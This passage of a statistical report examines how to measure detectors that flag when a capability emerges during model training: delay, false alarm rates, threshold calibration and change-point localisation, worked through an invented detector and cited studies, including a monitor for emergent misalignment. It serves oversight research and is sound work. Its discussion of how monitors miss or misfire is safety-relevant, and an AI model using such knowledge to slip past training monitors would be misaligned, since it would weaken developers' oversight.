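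Reporting the share of missed runs alongside the delay avoids most of this problem, because readers can then apply their own penalty. Itkin reports this share and gives the delay both ways.

### Medians, survival curves and deadlines

A median doesn't require a penalty value for missed detections as long as fewer than half the runs are misses, because misses can be ranked last. Detector A's ten truncated delays have a median of 7 checkpoints whether the miss counts as 50 or 900. Early alarms still lower the median, which is 9 among the eight runs without one. If more than half the runs had early alarms, the median truncated delay would be zero.

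The mean and median detection delay can differ widely. Rajput (2026), in *Transfer-Operator-Based Change Detection with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, ran 100 simulations in which the rule generating the data changed at step 20,000. The detector compared a moving window of data with a baseline and caught every change, with a mean delay of 75 steps and a standard deviation of 282. Since the windows started 100 steps apart, each delay was a multiple of 100. Given the mean and standard deviation, more than half of the delays must have been zero, so the median was zero and the mean came entirely from a minority of slow detections. The median doesn't reflect those slow detections, which matter when estimating how much damage a late alarm could do.

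A survival curve shows the whole distribution of delays by plotting the share of runs still without an alarm at each checkpoint after the change. For detector A's eight runs without an early alarm, the curve falls to 75% after 5 checkpoints, 37.5% after 10 and 25% after 20, then levels off at 12.5% because of the missed run. Adding up the curve over the first 100 checkpoints gives the conditional mean of 20.9 in the table above, which counts the miss as 100.

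Survival curves can also handle runs that continue for different lengths of time after the change. If the capability emerges at checkpoint 180 and the run ends at 200 without an alarm, the experimenter knows only that the delay exceeds 20 checkpoints. The standard Kaplan–Meier method counts this run as undetected for those 20 checkpoints, then drops it from the calculation. It assumes that runs that end early would have had typical delays if they had continued. That would be wrong if, for example, the developers stopped the runs with the slowest progress.

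For many decisions, a single point on the curve is enough. If developers plan to give a model internet access ten checkpoints after the capability emerges, they need to know how often the alarm comes in time. Detector A raises an alarm within ten checkpoints after the change in five of ten runs, and within twenty checkpoints in six. Early alarms and misses both count as failures, so neither can improve the result, which is an advantage over every average discussed so far. The drawback is that an alarm one checkpoint after the deadline counts the same as no alarm.

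The choice of measure can determine which detector is best. CUSUM is optimal under Lorden's measure. But Moustakides (2014), in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, replaced the average delay with the worst-case probability of detection. Under that criterion the best detector is the Shewhart test, which raises the alarm if the latest score alone is extreme enough. Accumulating evidence over many checkpoints gives a detector no advantage if it must respond at once.

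### Delay and lead time

A forecasting detector such as Howe's needs a different measure, lead time, which is the number of checkpoints from the alarm to the later emergence. It is calculated as max(0, τ − T), so late alarms score zero rather than early ones.

A signed delay equals the truncated delay minus the lead time. Detector A's nine alarms have a mean truncated delay of 7.4 and a mean lead time of 5.2, which gives a signed mean of 2.2. A report that called A an early-warning system could present the 5.2 as an achievement, even though it comes entirely from two alarms triggered by noise. Lead time is as easy to inflate as delay, because an alarm at checkpoint 1 in every run would have a lead time of 99 checkpoints. A forecasting study therefore needs evidence that its alarms respond to something real, such as a low alarm rate in runs where the capability never emerges.

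The same alarm can have both a delay and a lead time if the study tracks two events, so either number is hard to interpret unless the study names the event it refers to. In Aoyama and colleagues' small-update runs, for example, an alarm at 12,000 updates would have a delay of about 1,600 updates as a detector of the attention pattern, measured from when the attention score began to rise. It would have a lead time of about 36,100 updates as a forecast of when accuracy began to rise.

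### Units and the start of the clock

A delay in checkpoints depends on how often the developers save the model. Training steps don't have this problem, but steps differ in size. In Aoyama and colleagues' small-update runs, a delay of 1,000 updates is only about 2 million tokens. A large training run can get through that many in a single step. Tokens of training data are therefore the better unit for comparing runs with different update sizes. (Itkin's tokens are a different thing, since they count text that a finished model writes.)

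Averaging delays in one unit and converting the mean afterward can also give a wrong result when checkpoints are unevenly spaced. Suppose one run's delay spans two checkpoint intervals of 10 steps each, and another's spans two intervals of 1,000 steps each. The mean delay is two intervals, or 1,010 steps, but neither spacing converts the first figure into the second. The experimenter has to convert each run's delay before averaging.

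Delay given as a fraction of the run is easy to read but harder to interpret, because it depends on the run's length. Detector A's delay of 7.4 checkpoints is 3.7% of a 200-checkpoint run but would be 0.7% of a 1,000-checkpoint run, even though the detector would be no faster. Hours may matter most for deciding when to pause, and they should include the time taken to test each checkpoint. If testing takes as long as training for two more checkpoints, every alarm reaches the developers two checkpoints later than T.

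Papers also differ on where they start counting the delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that Lorden's original definition adds one to the delay, so an alarm at the change itself has a delay of 1 instead of 0. Moustakides's 2008 paper gets the same result by defining τ as the last moment before the change. Either convention would raise detector A's truncated mean from 7.4 to 8.2.

In Rajput's simulations, the time assigned to the alarm makes a much larger difference. Rajput measures delay from the change to the start of the first window that exceeds the threshold, using only windows that lie entirely after the change. But a live monitor can't evaluate a window until its last observation arrives. The table adds that waiting time to the reported delays.

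| Window length (steps) | Reported mean delay | Mean delay to the end of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 236 | 735 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 1,074 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 2,004 |

The longest window has the shortest reported delay, but it has the longest delay when delay is counted to the end of the window. These corrected figures may still be too high, because Rajput left windows that straddle the change out of the evaluation, and those windows could have raised an alarm sooner.

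Rajput also counts only alarms after the change and ignores earlier ones. With the 1,000-step window, 66% of the simulations had at least one alarm in the pre-change data that Rajput set aside to measure false alarms. The truncated definition would give all of those runs a delay of zero. The mean delay of 75 steps applies to a monitor that somebody resets after every false alarm, whereas the truncated delay applies to one that stops at its first alarm.

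## The probability of an alarm before the change

The pre-change false alarm probability, P(T < τ), is the probability that a run has at least one alarm before the change, so a run with five such alarms counts the same as a run with one.

Whether an online detector raises an alarm before τ depends only on the scores before τ. If the capability emerges at checkpoint 100, P(T < τ) is therefore the probability of an alarm in the first 99 checkpoints of a negative run, as long as the scores up to then have the same distribution in both kinds of run. Statisticians write P∞ for probabilities in a series that never changes, so this probability is P∞(T ≤ 99).

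### Other numbers that pass for a false alarm rate

Papers also report false alarms per checkpoint, per unit of time, or per negative run. The table uses detector A's ten invented runs to show how much these numbers can differ for the same detector.

| Measure | What it describes | Detector A |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-change false alarm probability | Share of runs with any alarm before τ | 2/10, or 20% |
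| Per-checkpoint rate | Chance of a first alarm at one checkpoint, given none so far | 2/945, or 0.21% |
| Average run length to false alarm | Mean number of checkpoints to the first alarm if nothing ever changes | about 470 |
| Count of early alarms | All alarms before τ, if the detector restarts after each one | not recorded |
| Alarm share on negative runs | Share of complete runs without the capability that have any alarm | about 35% expected |

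Detector A watched a total of 945 checkpoints before either a false alarm or the change: 62 in run 1, 91 in run 2 and 99 in each of the other eight. Dividing this total by the two alarms gives the average run length. Averaging the two alarm times would give 76.5, which is far too low because it leaves out the eight runs that reached the change without an alarm. The 35% estimate assumes that the false-alarm rate per checkpoint stays the same for all 200 checkpoints of a negative run. It is higher than 20% because a false alarm can occur at about twice as many checkpoints in a negative run as before the change.

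A count of early alarms can't replace the run-level share. Five early alarms in ten runs could mean one bad run or five.

Results from real models show a similar gap between rates per checkpoint and per run. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor for emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow task a model was trained on, on 36 training runs with 468 checkpoints. A run counted as dangerous once its measured rate of misalignment first crossed 6%, and the alarm came when the predicted rate first crossed the same threshold. The monitor had five false positives, a reported rate of 2.0%, which implies that the rate was calculated over about 250 checkpoints. But the alarm came before the crossing in 4 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, or 17%.

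### How small chances compound

If a detector has a chance p of a false alarm at each checkpoint and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in m checkpoints is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If a detector has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each of the 99 checkpoints before the change, the probability of at least one false alarm before the change is 63%. Keeping that probability at 5% requires a chance of about 0.05% per checkpoint.

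| Rate per checkpoint | 20 checkpoints before the change | 99 checkpoints | 500 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 39% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 5% | 22% |

A false alarm probability therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports the length of the pre-change period. A probability of 5% is much less impressive if the capability emerged at checkpoint 21 than if it emerged at checkpoint 501. If the emergence time varies, readers need its distribution.

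The relevant length is the number of checkpoints at which the detector could have raised an alarm. Many detectors use the start of a run to learn what normal scores look like. If a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per checkpoint cannot raise an alarm during the first 30 of the 99 checkpoints before the change, only 69 count, and the probability of a false alarm falls from 63% to 50%.

A detector with an average run length of 1,000 checkpoints and a constant false alarm rate has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint, and so a 9% chance of raising one before a capability emerges at checkpoint 100. If the rate isn't constant, we can infer almost nothing about a single run from the average run length. For example, a detector that always raises its false alarm at checkpoint 1,000 has the same average as one that raises it at checkpoint 1 in half the runs and at checkpoint 1,999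 in the rest. The probability of an alarm before checkpoint 100 is 0% for the first detector and 50% for the second.

Real checks are rarely independent, because neighbouring checkpoints have similar scores and a CUSUM total carries over from one checkpoint to the next. A simulation in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) shows the effect. It concerns offline analysis, but the arithmetic is the same. Song generated series of 120 observations with no change and tested 73 possible positions for one. Thresholds set for the middle position alone gave false positives there in 4% to 6% of the series. When the same thresholds were applied to the highest score over all 73 positions, 30% to 51% of the series gave a false positive. If the 73 tests had been independent, each with a 5% false-positive rate, 98% of the series would have given at least one. The actual rate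 was lower because neighbouring positions share most of their data, so their errors tend to happen together.

The formula remains correct with dependent checks if p is the chance of an alarm given no earlier one, as in the table for detector A. It overstates the risk if p is the share of normal checkpoints that exceed the threshold.

### The case for average run length

Since the measures can disagree so much, a researcher has to decide which one to hold fixed when setting the threshold. Much of the theory fixes a minimum average run length, and Itkin defends this choice for detectors of invented text. A typical answer has about 120 tokens, each of which gives the detector another chance of a false alarm, so limiting false alarms to 1% of truthful answers would require a rate of about 0.01% per token. Itkin wanted to compare detectors with the theoretical limit on how fast any detector can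 be. That limit applies to the rate per token, so using a rate per answer would have put the experiment and the theory in different units.

Itkin estimated the average run length by joining all the truthful answers into one stream, running the detector over it, resetting the detector after each alarm, and dividing the number of tokens by the number of alarms. Because the stream continues past the end of each answer, the length of a single answer doesn't limit the estimate.

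This is a good way to compare detectors, but it can hide how often a user would see a false alarm. At Itkin's rate of one false alarm per 100 truthful tokens, about 70% of truthful 120-token answers would contain at least one if alarms occurred independently. The true share may be lower, because the detector's scores change slowly from token to token and its alarms may cluster in a few answers. A developer who pauses training at every alarm likewise needs to know how many runs will have a false alarm.

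Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal network online change point localisation*, give a more practical argument for average run length. They built two versions of a detector for changes in networks, such as records of who meets whom. The first limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and the second guarantees a minimum average run length. They point out that a user with historical data from before any change can tune the second version to the desired average run length. The first version is harder to tune this way unless the stream has a known end.

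They also found a rule for converting between the two versions. The delay bounds are of the same order if the average run length is roughly the length of the pre-change period divided by the allowed false alarm probability. For a capability that emerges at checkpoint 100 and an allowed probability of 5%, the rule gives an average run length of 2,000 checkpoints. The compounding formula gives about 1,930.

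### The case for a fixed horizon

In *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) argue that most monitoring in practice ends at some point, and that a single false alarm can do real damage. Their main example is a learning algorithm that discards what it has learned and restarts whenever it detects a change in its environment. They limit P∞(T ≤ H), the probability of any false alarm by the last time step H, called the horizon.

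Limiting the probability of a false alarm over a fixed number of checkpoints suits a training run, which usually has a planned length. It also doesn't require anyone to know when the capability will emerge. If a detector has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in 200 checkpoints without a change, its chance of an alarm before the change point τ is at most 5% for every fixed τ up to 200.

A developer who knows the horizon can choose one constant threshold. In the hypothetical CUSUM example, the scores before the change are normal with a known mean and standard deviation, so a standard approximation gives the average run length for each threshold h. The last column assumes a constant false-alarm rate.

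| Threshold h | Average run length | Chance of an alarm in 99 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 340 | 25% |
| 5 | about 940 | 10% |
| 6 | about 2,600 | 4% |

Each increase of 1 in the threshold h multiplies the average run length by a little less than three. Itkin's simpler first-order formula, eʰ, has the right growth rate but gives only 55 checkpoints at h = 4. Simulating runs without a change is therefore safer than relying on this formula.

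If the horizon is unknown, a constant threshold can't work. Huang and Veeravalli note that CUSUM has a finite average run length, so its probability of a false alarm approaches 1 as the run gets longer. They instead raise the threshold as the run goes on. At checkpoint n it is

log(ζ(r) · nʳ / δ),

where δ is the allowed probability of any false alarm, r is a number greater than 1 that the user chooses, and ζ(r) is the sum 1 + 1/2ʳ + 1/3ʳ and so on. The chance that CUSUM exceeds this threshold at checkpoint n is at most δ / (ζ(r) · nʳ). These chances add up to δ however long the run continues.

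With δ = 5% and r = 2, the threshold is 3.5 at checkpoint 1, 8.1 at checkpoint 10 and 12.7 at checkpoint 100. A constant threshold of about 5.7 would hold the risk at 5% over 99 checkpoints, so not knowing when the run will end makes the detector much stricter, which adds some delay.

### Moving windows and unlimited streams

Some monitors run for years, and their users can tolerate an occasional false alarm. In *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026) worked on phone data from adolescents and young adults with unstable moods, where a change in behaviour might call for an intervention. Too many false alarms lead to unnecessary follow-up, and staff learn to ignore the alerts. The paper's method limits the probability of at least one false alarm in each window of a given length, such as seven days.

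To set the threshold, they simulated 1,000 series without a change. They recorded the strongest evidence for a change on any day in each series' window and chose a threshold that only the allowed share of series exceeded. Because they ran the full procedure on each series, the threshold accounted for the overlap between one day's data and the next. On another 1,000 simulated series for each setting, the share with a false alarm was close to the 10% or 20% they aimed for.

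The simpler alternatives did worse. Unadjusted testing at 5% every day gave too many false alarms, especially over 14 days. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed probability by the number of days, gave fewer false alarms than the target and missed more real changes. The Šidák correction, which inverts the compounding formula and so treats the days as independent, did the same.

Even if the probability of a false alarm is limited in each window, false alarms can still accumulate over a longer period. Martin and colleagues used a limit of 20% per seven days for the phone data. If false alarms in separate weeks were independent, the chance of at least one in 99 days at that limit would be about 96%.

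The strictest option limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, even if monitoring never stops. Song shows that this limit implies the others. A detector with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm also has at most a 5% chance by any horizon, and its average run length is infinite because at least 95% of unchanged streams never trigger it. The other limits don't imply this one. If a detector has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at every step, its average run length is 1,000 steps, but it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

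Huang and Veeravalli's rising threshold meets this strictest limit. Yu and colleagues prove that one of their detectors also meets it, but they tuned that detector for their simulations by limiting false alarms only over the first 150 or 200 observations, so the simulations tested control over a fixed horizon.

The fixed horizon is the best choice for a single training run of known length because it limits the same event that P(T < τ) measures. Average run length is more useful for a monitor that restarts after each alarm and for comparing detectors across runs of different lengths.

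### Setting the threshold on separate runs

All of these methods need examples of normal scores. If an experimenter sets the threshold and measures false alarms on the same runs, the measured rate mostly reflects how the threshold was chosen. Suppose an experimenter records the highest CUSUM total before the change in each of ten runs and sets the threshold just above the largest of these. None of those runs can then have an early alarm, but a new run from the same source has about a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of one, since each of the eleven runs is equally likely to have the highest total. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 runs, and reducing it to 1% takes 99.

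These rates are averages over many possible sets of calibration runs. If the ten runs were unusually quiet, the threshold would be too low, and its false alarm rate would stay above 9% however many new runs the experimenter tested. Song therefore used 10,000 simulated series to set each threshold and another 2,000 to measure its false positive rate. With fewer series, thresholds for low false alarm probabilities are unreliable. Yu and colleagues used 200 simulations to set some thresholds for a 1% probability, so each depended on the two or three most extreme runs.

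The experimenter should also calibrate the probability of a false alarm over the whole run. Rajput sets the threshold from the scores of single windows, for example at the level that 95% of normal windows stay below. This fixes the false alarm rate per window, which helps explain how 66% of the simulations described in the previous section could have at least one alarm before the change. Rajput's theory includes a limit on the false alarm probability across many windows, which is the single-window limit multiplied by the number of windows. Rajput also warns that real changes in the calibration data will raise the threshold and make the detector less sensitive. In a training run, this could happen if the capability had already begun to emerge in the checkpoints that the experimenter treated as normal.

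When normal runs are scarce, shuffling the scores of one run can supply more, but only if neighbouring scores are unrelated. Song tested shuffling on 1,000 series with no change, in which each value had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. A test meant to have a 5% false positive rate falsely detected a change in 488 of them. Shuffling intact blocks of 20 observations kept most of the correlation and lowered the rate to 4.5%, but a series of 120 observations has only six such blocks, and the test found far fewer real changes.

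### What a few runs can show

Detector A raised an early alarm in two of ten runs, an estimated probability of 20%. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%. If the true probability were below that range, two or more early alarms in ten runs would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above the range, two or fewer would be just as unlikely. Ten runs are therefore too few to distinguish a very good detector from one that raises an early alarm in half of all runs. With 20 early alarms in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to about 13% to 29%.

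The average run length is equally uncertain. Two alarms in 945 checkpoints are consistent with any average from about 130 to 3,900 checkpoints, even if the alarm rate is constant.

Intervals also help to judge whether a threshold worked as planned. In one of Yu and colleagues' settings, a detector tuned for a 5% false alarm probability over 150 observations raised an early alarm in 6 of 100 runs. The interval is about 2% to 13%, so the result is consistent with the planned 5%, but also with a true rate of 10%.

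A detector may have some probability of raising an early alarm even if it raised none in testing. If that probability is p, the chance of no early alarms in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so values up to about 3/n remain plausible. For small n, 3/n is a little too high, and the exact limit for ten runs without an early alarm is 26%. Howe reports no false alarms in 33 negative runs with the final version of the detector, which still allows a rate of about 9%. Ruling out a rate of 5% by the same standard takes 59 runs without an alarm, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

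These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but runs that differ only in the random seed often share the same architecture, training data and test questions. If one stretch of the data causes a temporary rise in the scores, it can trigger a false alarm in every run that uses the same data order. Ten such runs can show how the detector behaves in that configuration, but they provide little evidence about its behavior in others.

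A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per configuration and ρ here is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same configuration. With five configurations of ten runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the 50 runs are equivalent to about 14 independent ones. If none had an early alarm, the plausible upper limit on the probability of one would be about 22% instead of 6%. Adding configurations helps more than adding seeds. Howe recommends measuring the false alarm rate again after any change to the training recipe that could shift the time of emergence.

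### When an early alarm has found something

P(T < τ) counts every alarm before τ as false, but some early alarms may respond to a real change in the model. A model might form part of the mechanism behind a capability before its test scores improve, and a sensitive detector could pick that up. Such an alarm is still too early to mark when the capability emerges, but it isn't caused by noise.

Runs in which the capability emerges can't show on their own whether a precursor or noise triggered an early alarm, because in these runs even a random early alarm is followed by a real emergence. The timing of the alarms gives some evidence. Alarms triggered by a precursor should cluster shortly before τ, while alarms from constant noise should be spread over the whole pre-change period. Detector A's two early alarms are too few to show either pattern.

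Negative runs, in which the capability never emerges, help show whether early alarms are noise. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in the first 99 checkpoints of 8 out of 20 runs in which the capability later emerges. If it also raises an alarm that early in 7 out of 20 negative runs, its early alarms are probably noise. If it raises none in the negative runs, the detector is probably responding to something connected with the capability, since a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The comparison has to cover the same checkpoints in both groups, because a complete negative run gives the detector more chances to raise an alarm.

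The misalignment experiment had 36 runs, of which 24 became dangerous and 12 stayed benign. All four false positives were early alarms in runs that later became dangerous. This is consistent with the monitor detecting a real rise before the measured rate reached 6%. But the evidence is weak, because four runs picked at random from the 36 would all be ones that became dangerous about 18% of the time.

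A negative run is useful only if it resembles the other runs in everything except the capability. If its scores are less noisy, perhaps because the experimenter used a smaller network, it will have fewer false alarms for that reason alone. It also has to be long enough. In some of the smaller Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, the jump did not come within 143,000 steps but might have come later. An alarm near the end of such a run could be an early sign of a jump that nobody observed.

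The hardest negative runs are those in which the supposed precursor appears but the capability never does. Howe advises creating some of these by training on a task that rewards the model for forming the precursor mechanism without producing the capability. In all ten of Howe's runs of this type, a detector that monitored only the precursor raised a false alarm. Ordinary negative runs, in which the precursor never forms, could not have exposed this problem. To solve it, Howe raised the alarm only when the internal mechanism and a gradual measure of the model's behaviour both changed at the same checkpoint.

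## Error in the estimated time of the change

The localisation error, |τ̂ − τ|, matters when developers need to know which saved checkpoints have the capability. An online detector uses only scores up to T, so its estimate τ̂ is never later than T.

The table compares the two as estimates of τ in detector A's invented runs.

| Runs | Mean error of τ̂ | Mean error if T is the estimate |
|---|---|---|
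| All nine with an alarm | 7.6 | 12.7 |
| Seven detections | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| Two false alarms | 28.5 | 23.5 |

In the seven detections, the error of the alarm time T equals the delay, so a study that uses T as its estimate of the change time measures delay twice and does not measure localisation. In the two false alarms, T is a better estimate than τ̂, but only because both times fall before the change and τ̂ is earlier.

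### How a detector dates the change

In run 4, detector A took its estimate of 101 from CUSUM's last reset before the alarm. A maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the change time that makes the observed scores most probable, gives the same answer if the detector knows the distribution of scores before and after the change and uses only the scores up to the alarm. In *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor*, Roda-Salichs, Gasbarri and colleagues (2025) used CUSUM to detect weak magnetic fields. They call the estimate a byproduct of the alarm because CUSUM has already compared all the candidate change times when it crosses the threshold.

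The comparison also shows how close the other candidates came to being chosen. For run 4, the table lists the total evidence from each candidate to the alarm at checkpoint 104.

| Candidate change time | Evidence up to the alarm | Likelihood relative to 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 3.1 | 37% |
| 98 | 3.8 | 74% |
| 99 | 3.4 | 50% |
| 100 (true) | 3.7 | 67% |
| 101 (estimate) | 4.1 | 100% |
| 102 | 3.5 | 55% |
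| 103 | 2.1 | 14% |
| 104 | 1.3 | 6% |

The scores hardly favour 101 over 98 or 100.

If training continues after the alarm, the developers can repeat the estimate with the whole run. When the alarm is correct and the detector uses the right score distributions, this rarely changes the estimate much. The estimate for run 4 would move only if later scores brought the total from 4.1 back to zero, which has a probability of at most e⁻⁴·¹, or less than 2%. Repeating the estimate helps more when the developers don't know the new average score in advance, because the detector then has to estimate that average from the few scores between the change and the alarm.

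Re-estimating the time of the change at the end of the run matters most after a false alarm. In run 1, the detector raises the alarm at checkpoint 62 and estimates that the change happened at checkpoint 55. The next 37 scores still come from before the change, and each subtracts 0.5 from the total on average, so the total almost certainly returns to zero. An estimate from the whole run would probably be close to checkpoint 100. Experimenters should therefore say whether they calculated τ̂ at the alarm or at the end of the run. Only the estimate made at the alarm shows what the developers would have known when they had to decide whether to pause.

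### Estimates from false-alarm runs

Detector A's nine localisation errors are 45, 12, 1, 1, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 0. The two false alarms account for 57 of the total of 68. The median is 2, which describes the detections much better than the mean of 7.6.

The estimated time from a false alarm probably doesn't mean anything. In run 1, the detector dated the change to checkpoint 55 before any change had occurred. The size of the error mostly reflects how long the capability took to emerge afterward. If it had emerged at checkpoint 500 instead of 100, the same alarm and estimate would have produced an error of 445 checkpoints instead of 45.

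I would not simply drop these runs, though the third option of averaging them in silently is worse.

Dropping the runs with false alarms gives a mean error of 1.6 for correct alarms. Like the conditional delay, this mean depends on which runs reach the change without an alarm. Reporting it with the mean over all nine runs and the number of false alarms lets readers see how much of the error comes from false alarms and how much from mistimed correct ones.

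### Why more data doesn't remove the error

Unlike most estimates, the estimated time of a change improves only up to a point as data accumulate. Suppose the change happened at either checkpoint 95 or checkpoint 100. In both cases, the scores before 95 come from the old distribution and the scores from 100 onward come from the new one, so only the five scores from 95 to 99 can help to distinguish the two times. Another thousand checkpoints at either end would improve the estimates of the two distributions' averages, but there would still be only five scores that could separate the candidates.

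Even with infinitely many scores before and after a change, the maximum-likelihood estimate of when it happened still has an error. Hinkley (1970), in *Inference about the change-point in a sequence of random variables*, worked this out for normally distributed scores whose average shifts. Yao (1987), in *Approximating the Distribution of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate of the Change-Point*, explains that as the series gets longer, the distribution of the estimate approaches the one for an infinitely long series.

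The error in the estimated time of the change depends on the shift in the average score, κ, and the standard deviation of the scores, σ. Two candidate times m checkpoints apart place the m scores between them on different sides of the change. The shift changes the sum of those scores by mκ, while noise changes it by about σ√m. The shift stands out only when mκ is larger than σ√m, that is, when m is larger than σ²/κ², so candidate times closer together than that are hard to tell apart.

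The table gives the chance that the maximum-likelihood estimate is exactly right when the scores are independent and normal, the averages before and after the change are known, and there are very many scores on each side of it.

| Shift κ | σ²/κ² in checkpoints | Chance that τ̂ = τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 4 | 9% |
| σ | 1 | 28% |
| 2σ | 0.25 | 64% |
| 3σ | 0.11 | 86% |

In the limit of small shifts, which Yao studied, the mean absolute error is 3σ²/κ², or 12 checkpoints for a shift of half a standard deviation. The invented series has κ = σ, so the formula gives about 3 checkpoints. Detector A's mean error of 1.6 checkpoints over its seven detections is slightly smaller than this by chance.

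Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2020), in *A Note on Online Change Point Detection*, give σ²/κ² as a lower bound, up to a constant, on the worst-case estimation error of any method, online or offline. Their setting has independent scores, tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and an abrupt shift in the average. In the online case, they use the alarm time as the estimate, so their "estimation error" is what this report calls delay. The delay of their own detector is of the order

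(σ²/κ²) · log(Δ/α),

where Δ is the number of scores before the change and α is the allowed probability of a false alarm. With 99 scores before the change and α = 5%, the logarithm is 7.6. This helps explain how a detector can take ten checkpoints to raise an alarm and then date the change to within two. It needs strong evidence to rule out a false alarm, but much less to choose between nearby dates once a change is clear.

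### The limit set by checkpoint spacing

Testing each checkpoint on more questions can reduce σ. If the scatter comes from individual questions switching independently between right and wrong, using four times as many questions halves σ. In the invented series, this would raise the chance of dating the change exactly from 28% to 64%.

When a jump in the score is large compared with the noise, the timing error depends mainly on the spacing of the checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues' range of 1.7 percentage points over 30 checkpoints corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, if the scores were independent and normal. A sudden jump of 2 points would then be five standard deviations, and the change would almost always be dated to the right checkpoint. But late in a Pythia run, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. If the capability is equally likely to emerge at any moment in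 a gap, dating the change to the next checkpoint gives a mean error of 500 steps, and dating it to the middle of the gap gives 250. No detector that uses only these checkpoints can have a mean error below 250 steps, which is one reason to treat τ as an interval.

A reported timing error of zero can hide a real difference. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, used a mathematical theory to predict when small linear networks would learn to combine relations they had been taught separately. The predictions came from the networks' starting weights and training data rather than from a detector, but the evaluation schedule limits how precisely either can be scored. Rydel tested the networks every 25 epochs (passes through the training data). The median absolute timing error was zero, and at least 98.8% of the predictions were within one interval of the observed time. An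 error of zero means that the predicted and observed times fell on the same evaluation, so the underlying times could still have differed by almost 25 epochs.

How much a timing error matters also depends on how long learning takes. In another of Rydel's experiments, the deepest networks took a median of 60 epochs to reach 90% accuracy after a new fact made the combinations learnable. The median timing error was 10 epochs, which was only one evaluation interval but a sixth of the typical learning time. In the first experiment, the shallowest networks took at least 4,000 epochs to learn a typical rule, so an error of 10 epochs would hardly have mattered.

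### Early and late estimates

Taking the absolute value of the error hides whether an estimate is early or late, and the two cause different problems. Suppose developers respond to an alarm by returning to the last checkpoint before τ̂. In run 6, τ̂ is 97, so they return to checkpoint 96 and lose three checkpoints of harmless training. In run 8, τ̂ is 104, so they return to checkpoint 103, which already has the capability they were trying to remove.

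The signed error, τ̂ − τ, is negative when the estimate is too early and positive when it is too late. Detector A's mean signed error is +0.4 over the seven detections. Over all nine runs it is −6.0, but this apparent bias towards early estimates comes from the false alarms.

Signed errors also show whether an error can be corrected. A detector that is always five checkpoints late has the same mean absolute error as one that is five early in half its runs and five late in the rest. Subtracting five from every estimate fixes the first detector, but no constant correction helps the second. The mean signed error can't replace the mean absolute error, because it is zero for the second detector even though every estimate is off by five. Reporting both means distinguishes the two detectors, as does plotting every signed error when there are only a few runs.

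### Confidence sets after an alarm

A confidence set lists all the checkpoints at which the change could plausibly have happened, so it shows the uncertainty that a single estimated time leaves out. A method's 90% confidence sets should contain the true change time in at least 90% of runs.

Standard offline methods don't guarantee this after an online alarm. Saha and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* that those methods assume a fixed number of observations, whereas a detector stops at a time that depends on the scores. For example, the last score before a CUSUM alarm is always high enough to push the total over the threshold, so it isn't typical. Stopping can also bias the estimated date. When an alarm comes only one or two checkpoints after the change, it is often because scores that were high by chance had already raised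 the total, and those scores pull τ̂ to before the change.

False alarms create a more basic difficulty. After a false alarm, the true change time lies in the future, so no set of checkpoints up to the alarm can contain it. In an earlier paper, Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, prove that such sets can't reach 90% coverage for every possible change time if the detector has a finite average run length. They therefore aim for coverage among the runs without a false alarm:

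P(τ ∈ C | T ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − α,

where C is the confidence set and α is the allowed error, such as 10%.

Their method tests each checkpoint t up to the alarm as a possible change time. It removes t from the set if a change at some earlier or later checkpoint would make the scores at least 2/(α · rₜ) times as probable as a change at t would, where rₜ is the probability of reaching t without an earlier alarm if nothing changed. The threshold includes rₜ because the guarantee covers only runs that reach the true change without an earlier alarm. If only half of all runs do, wrongly excluding the true change time in 5% of all runs means excluding it in 10% of the runs covered.

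In run 4, rₜ is about 0.75 near checkpoint 100, so a 90% set excludes a checkpoint only if a change at another checkpoint makes the scores about 27 times as probable. Checkpoints 97 to 104 all stay in the set. Even 104 stays, because a change at 101 makes the scores only about 16 times as probable as a change at 104 does. The set therefore contains at least eight checkpoints, although the estimate was wrong by only one.

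Saha and Ramdas's simulations gave similar results. With a shift of one standard deviation and a CUSUM detector that was given both distributions, their 90% sets contained 9 to 12 observations on average and covered the true change in 91% to 95% of the runs without a false alarm. The mean delay was about 13 observations. In a case closer to a real training run, where the detector and the sets had to allow for a range of averages both before and after the change, the sets grew to between 15 and 24 observations.

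They also tested an older method, by Wu, which builds its set around CUSUM's last zero. Its target coverage was 90%, but its actual coverage was only 77% to 84% among runs without a false alarm, even though its sets were slightly larger than those from their own method. With the change at observation 500, coverage over all runs fell to between 44% and 58% for the two methods, mostly because false alarms had stopped roughly four in ten runs before the change.

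The impossibility result does not apply to a detector that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. If that probability is at most 5%, and a confidence set contains the true change time in 90% of runs with a correct alarm, then the set contains it in at least 85.5% of all runs (0.90 × 0.95).

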